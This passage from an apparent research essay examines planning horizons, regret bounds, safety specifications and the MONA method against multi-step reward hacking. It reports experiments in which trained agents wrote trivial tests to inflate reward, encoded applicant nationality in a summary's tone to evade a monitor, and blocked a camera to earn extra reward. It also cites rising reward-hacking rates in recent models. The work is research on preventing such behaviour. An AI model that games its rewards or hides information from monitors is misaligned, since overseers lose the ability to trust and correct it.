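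Pessimism can replace some of the missing knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviors and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car's plan must be safe even if they do. The planner then can't benefit from a mistaken prediction that the pedestrian will wait. But a large enough set of possibilities rules out nearly every useful plan.

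It also helps to keep the specification separate from the planner's objective. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. However, if the planner can check candidates without limit, it ends up also searching for ones that pass the check. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check improved planning on Wall, but success still fell when the search continued for too long.

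Two other proposals take effect after the system starts acting. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. The operators can also approve the system for a limited time and verify it again before extending its use. In the example with ε = 0.001, a limit of 100 steps raises the guarantee from 37% to 90%. But ten such periods in a row bring it back to 37% unless the operators learn something between periods that improves the model or reveals a problem.

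Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate models should be possible as well. This argument is stronger for deliberate harm than for accidents, because a planner with an inaccurate model can still cause an accident, for example by routing a robot through a wall that the model omits.

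### Regret bounds for idealized learners

Some research programs, such as Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, try to prove, before anyone builds an agent, that it will learn to act well. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls the agenda's approach "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers state precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them.

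Many of these criteria concern regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than it would have earned with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the length of the task, the share of reward the agent loses approaches zero. An agent can't achieve this by trial and error if the environment contains traps, meaning mistakes it can never undo. If one of two identical doors leads to a trap, an agent that picks at random loses on average about half of all future reward, however well it plans afterwards.

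Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. An early version achieved slowly growing regret in a single run without resets, but it assumed that the advisor was more likely to choose the optimal action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakens this assumption for agents that can observe their own rewards. The advisor has to avoid traps but needs to choose the best action only some of the time.

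Most learning theory also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for situations where this assumption fails. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a paper Kosoy coauthored, uses such sets to prove regret bounds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares what the two theories can prove about general environments and uses examples to explore the limits of infra-Bayesian learning.

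A regret bound for an agent that plans with the task's own discount does not automatically apply to one that uses a lower discount. But the first step in the proof of Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 2 can extend a bound on the loss under the planning discount. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then for any policy

loss under γ_eval ≤ loss under γ + R_max·(h_eval − h)

where h and h_eval are again the effective horizons of the planner and the task. The added term can be a share 1 − h/h_eval of the largest possible value. With a planning horizon of 10 steps, that is 90% for a task with a horizon of 100 and 99% for one with a horizon of 1,000. A proof that the lost share approaches zero therefore survives in general only if the planner's horizon grows almost as fast as the task's. With horizons of 9,900 and 10,000 steps, for example, the term is 1%.

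The added term is a worst case. Other guarantees, such as Theorem 2 and Hu and colleagues' bound for fixed datasets, already account for the agent's use of a lower discount factor, so shortening the horizon doesn't invalidate them. Regularization is therefore compatible with provable guarantees, although the resulting bounds may be weak.

A lower discount can even provide a guarantee similar to those of infra-Bayesianism. Suppose rewards are known and non-negative, and every outcome's true probability is at least 1 − ε times the model's estimate, with ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval. Then for every policy

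V(s; π, M, γ_eval) ≥ V(s; π, M̂, γ)

If the environment behaves like the model with probability 1 − ε at each step, and anything else that happens contributes at least zero, then a planner that maximizes value under the lower discount also maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the real task. For γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, 1 − ε is about 0.91, so an outcome that the model expects half the time must actually occur at least 45% of the time. The condition fails if the model gives any probability to an outcome that can't happen, such as passing through a wall.

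### Average value and rare catastrophes

All these bounds apply to average value. If values range from 0 to 100, a guarantee that an agent loses at most 1 on average still allows a 1% chance that it loses everything at the start. With non-negative rewards, destroying a building also counts as no worse than standing idle under this guarantee.

A large penalty for catastrophes lets a small bound on the loss limit their probability, but it also increases the data needed to get that bound. If the penalty is a million, a loss of at most 1 means that the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds the optimal policy's by roughly one in a million at most. However, the bounds grow in proportion to the range of rewards, and estimation errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size. If the penalty makes the range 10,000 times larger, the agent therefore needs 100 million times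 as much data for the same bound.

The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can directly limit the probability of a catastrophe, so high rewards elsewhere cannot offset the risk. Showing that this probability is very low remains difficult. In their example, an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, and one could conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete the test 37% of the time. The conclusion also fails if conditions change, such as when other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

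### Imperfect planning as a safeguard

If faithful optimization is dangerous, a short planning horizon might make an agent safer, because an agent that plans only ten steps ahead has little reason to spend them gaining influence it could use much later. But if the designers chose the short horizon because it improves performance, they will lengthen it as the model becomes more accurate. The restraint therefore weakens as the agent becomes more capable, when a safeguard would matter most.

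Developers also have a reason to remove short-sightedness from language-model agents. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by following chains of links through a database of facts. It varied only the planning method, keeping the language model and evaluation signal the same. When agents chose the best-looking link at each step, accuracy fell rapidly as questions required longer chains, mainly because of short-sighted early choices. Looking ahead helped agents avoid early mistakes and recover from those they made.

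A short horizon can also make an agent more dangerous, because it gives delayed harm little weight. A loss of 100 after 50 steps is discounted to 100·γ⁵⁰, which is about 0.5 for γ = 0.9 and 60 for γ = 0.99. If the action that causes the loss earns 1 immediately, the planner takes it whenever γ is below about 0.91. This happens even if the objective describes the harm correctly and the model predicts it perfectly.

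The effect of a short horizon on safety depends on why the harm occurs. A short horizon reduces the incentive for harm that is a step toward a distant reward, such as disabling a shutdown switch. But it also removes the reason to avoid actions that are rewarded now and cause harm later as a side effect, such as skipping maintenance.

### Horizons shortened for safety

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon because the reward function may be wrong, not because the model is. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this form of reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps work only in combination. A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

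r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training ignores all later rewards, as with a discount of 0. The agent can still act with foresight, but it learns that foresight from the overseer and not from the results of its own long plans.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and rewards that immediately follow. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent may still try to make a bad action look good.

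Short-sighted training can still produce good results. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the MONA policy is optimal. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The approval works like the value estimate at the end of a short search. In the delayed-harm example, an overseer who foresees the loss of 100 can reduce the approval by 60, and the agent will avoid the action without looking ahead. If the overseer doesn't foresee the loss, the approval provides no protection.

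Farquhar and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues but distinguish reward hacking from overfitting, because an agent can hack its reward even if it generalizes perfectly. More data can justify a longer horizon when the model is inaccurate, but it doesn't fix a wrong reward function. A horizon chosen to limit reward hacking therefore need not lengthen as the model improves.

They also describe a version that optimizes over M steps. Unlike a lower discount, this cutoff gives rewards after step M no weight, however large.

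### Three tests of MONA

In each test, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning and changed only the training horizon. The first two tests used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the agent wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. The agent trained this way earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

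In the loan task, the agent summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the information in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA agent's performance did not drop sharply, and it scored about as well as possible without using the nationality.

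The loan task also showed that we may learn little from a monitor that raises no flags. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still concealed it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for more reward. Agents trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box as intended, while those trained with a long horizon blocked the camera. With inaccurate approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task. Even with very noisy approval, at least one horizon length gave good performance without reward hacking.

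### Costs, limits and later tests

The overseer has to base approval on their judgment of the plan, not on its results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the agent make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. This limits how much an overseer can rely on accurate simulations, since approval based on simulated outcomes can reward the same hidden strategies as ordinary training.

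MONA also prevents an agent from discovering good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a blunder. A developer who shortens the horizon to reduce overfitting expects better results, but one who uses MONA accepts a lower measured reward in return for safety.

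MONA doesn't rule out multi-step reward hacking either. The first steps of a hack may happen to earn reward within the horizon, or the agent may have acquired harmful tendencies in earlier training. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers.

So far, the evidence that MONA works with a learned overseer is weak. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began with the original team's released results, in which ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA with exact approval led to reward hacking in 0% of cases and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with classifiers that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behavior. The best agent never hacked its reward, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time.

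That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack its reward. The result therefore doesn't establish whether learned approval prevents hacking or whether the agent had not learned enough to try it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. The need may now be greater, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. In one set of tests it cites, the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer intended.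 These rates don't distinguish single-step hacks from those that require several coordinated steps, and MONA would help only with the latter.
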